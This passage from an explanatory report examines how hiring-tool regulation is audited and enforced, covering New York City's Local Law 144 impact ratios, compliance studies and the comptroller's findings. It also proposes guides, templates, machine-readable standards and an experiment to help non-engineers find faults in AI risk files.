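Authorities are in a better position than applicants, because the AI Act requires providers to hand over documentation on request. An inspector still has to know what to ask for, since the file on a hiring tool could contain hundreds of pages and she might need only four facts: the limit, the date it was set, the test result for each group and the test date.

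### Audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions on hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

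The law is unusually specific about the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The result, called the impact ratio, is easy to explain, and two auditors with the same data should get the same figure.

But the city requires these ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit could miss the hiring tool's problems with age and career gaps. Even if it covered career gaps, the ratio in the earlier example would be 9% / 10.1% ≈ 0.89. That looks quite good, although the tool missed 40% of the deserving applicants in that group. The law also has no failing score, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool. (It might then lose a case under discrimination law.)

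Early research found hardly any publicly visible audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not have used such tools and others could decide that their tool did not "substantially" assist a decision. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider cannot distinguish these cases from a violation.

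Another 2024 study, by Lara Groves and colleagues, explains part of the problem from the auditors' side, drawing on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. The law left important terms unclear, including which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software suppliers and employers settled the meanings among themselves. The study concludes that the results failed to protect applicants. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each difficulty was, but they do show that a precise formula is of limited use if its scope is vaguely defined.

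Regulators had trouble too. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city enforced the law. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might be lawful on closer inspection, but a difference this large suggests that the department needed a better procedure for deciding what counts as a violation.

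The AI Act could have similar problems because it also depends partly on providers' own judgement and on national authorities with varying experience. New York's experience also suggests a simple improvement. If every employer had to file a short statement, even just to declare that it uses no such tool, an inspector could at least tell whether an employer without an audit had skipped a required one or didn't need one.

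### Guides, templates and machine-readable standards

Plain-language guides are the simplest remedy. A guide to prEN 18228 could explain each misleading term with an example and follow one product from hazard to residual risk. Writing it might cost less than one company spends on legal advice about the same questions. Standards are under copyright, so a charity would probably need permission to print the full text with comments, but it could explain the requirements in its own words. The guide would have no legal force, so a lawyer would still have to check the original before relying on a requirement in court.

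If a template required every provider to put its acceptability criterion, the date and the test results on the first page of the risk management file, an inspector could compare ten hiring tools in a morning. ISO/IEC 42006 includes such a template for certificates. But the AI practitioners whom Nahar and colleagues observed skipped sections of their templates or completed them after the work was over. A template therefore needs a few fields that are hard to fill in without doing the work, such as the number of people over 50 in the test data.

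A machine-readable standard would express its terms and requirements in a form that software can process. A program could then search a provider's records for a hazard with no control, or a criterion dated after the test. The standard could also link every term to its definition, which would have prevented the wrong cross-references in prEN 18228. Software can't judge whether a 2% limit is fair, though. The modest uptake of the AI Risk Ontology reflects interest among researchers and doesn't show whether inspectors would benefit.

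An experiment could measure how much these remedies help. Researchers would recruit inspectors, lawyers and purchasing managers without engineering training and give each of them the risk management file of an invented hiring tool. The file would contain one serious fault, such as an acceptability limit that the company set after it saw the results. Half of the participants would get only the standard, and the other half would also get a plain-language guide. If 50% of the first group and 70% of the second found the fault, the researchers would need about

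(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some participants should get a file with no fault, because a guide that makes people suspicious of everything would also raise the first score. A third group, of engineers with only the standard, would show whether the difficulty lies in the readers' training or in the text.
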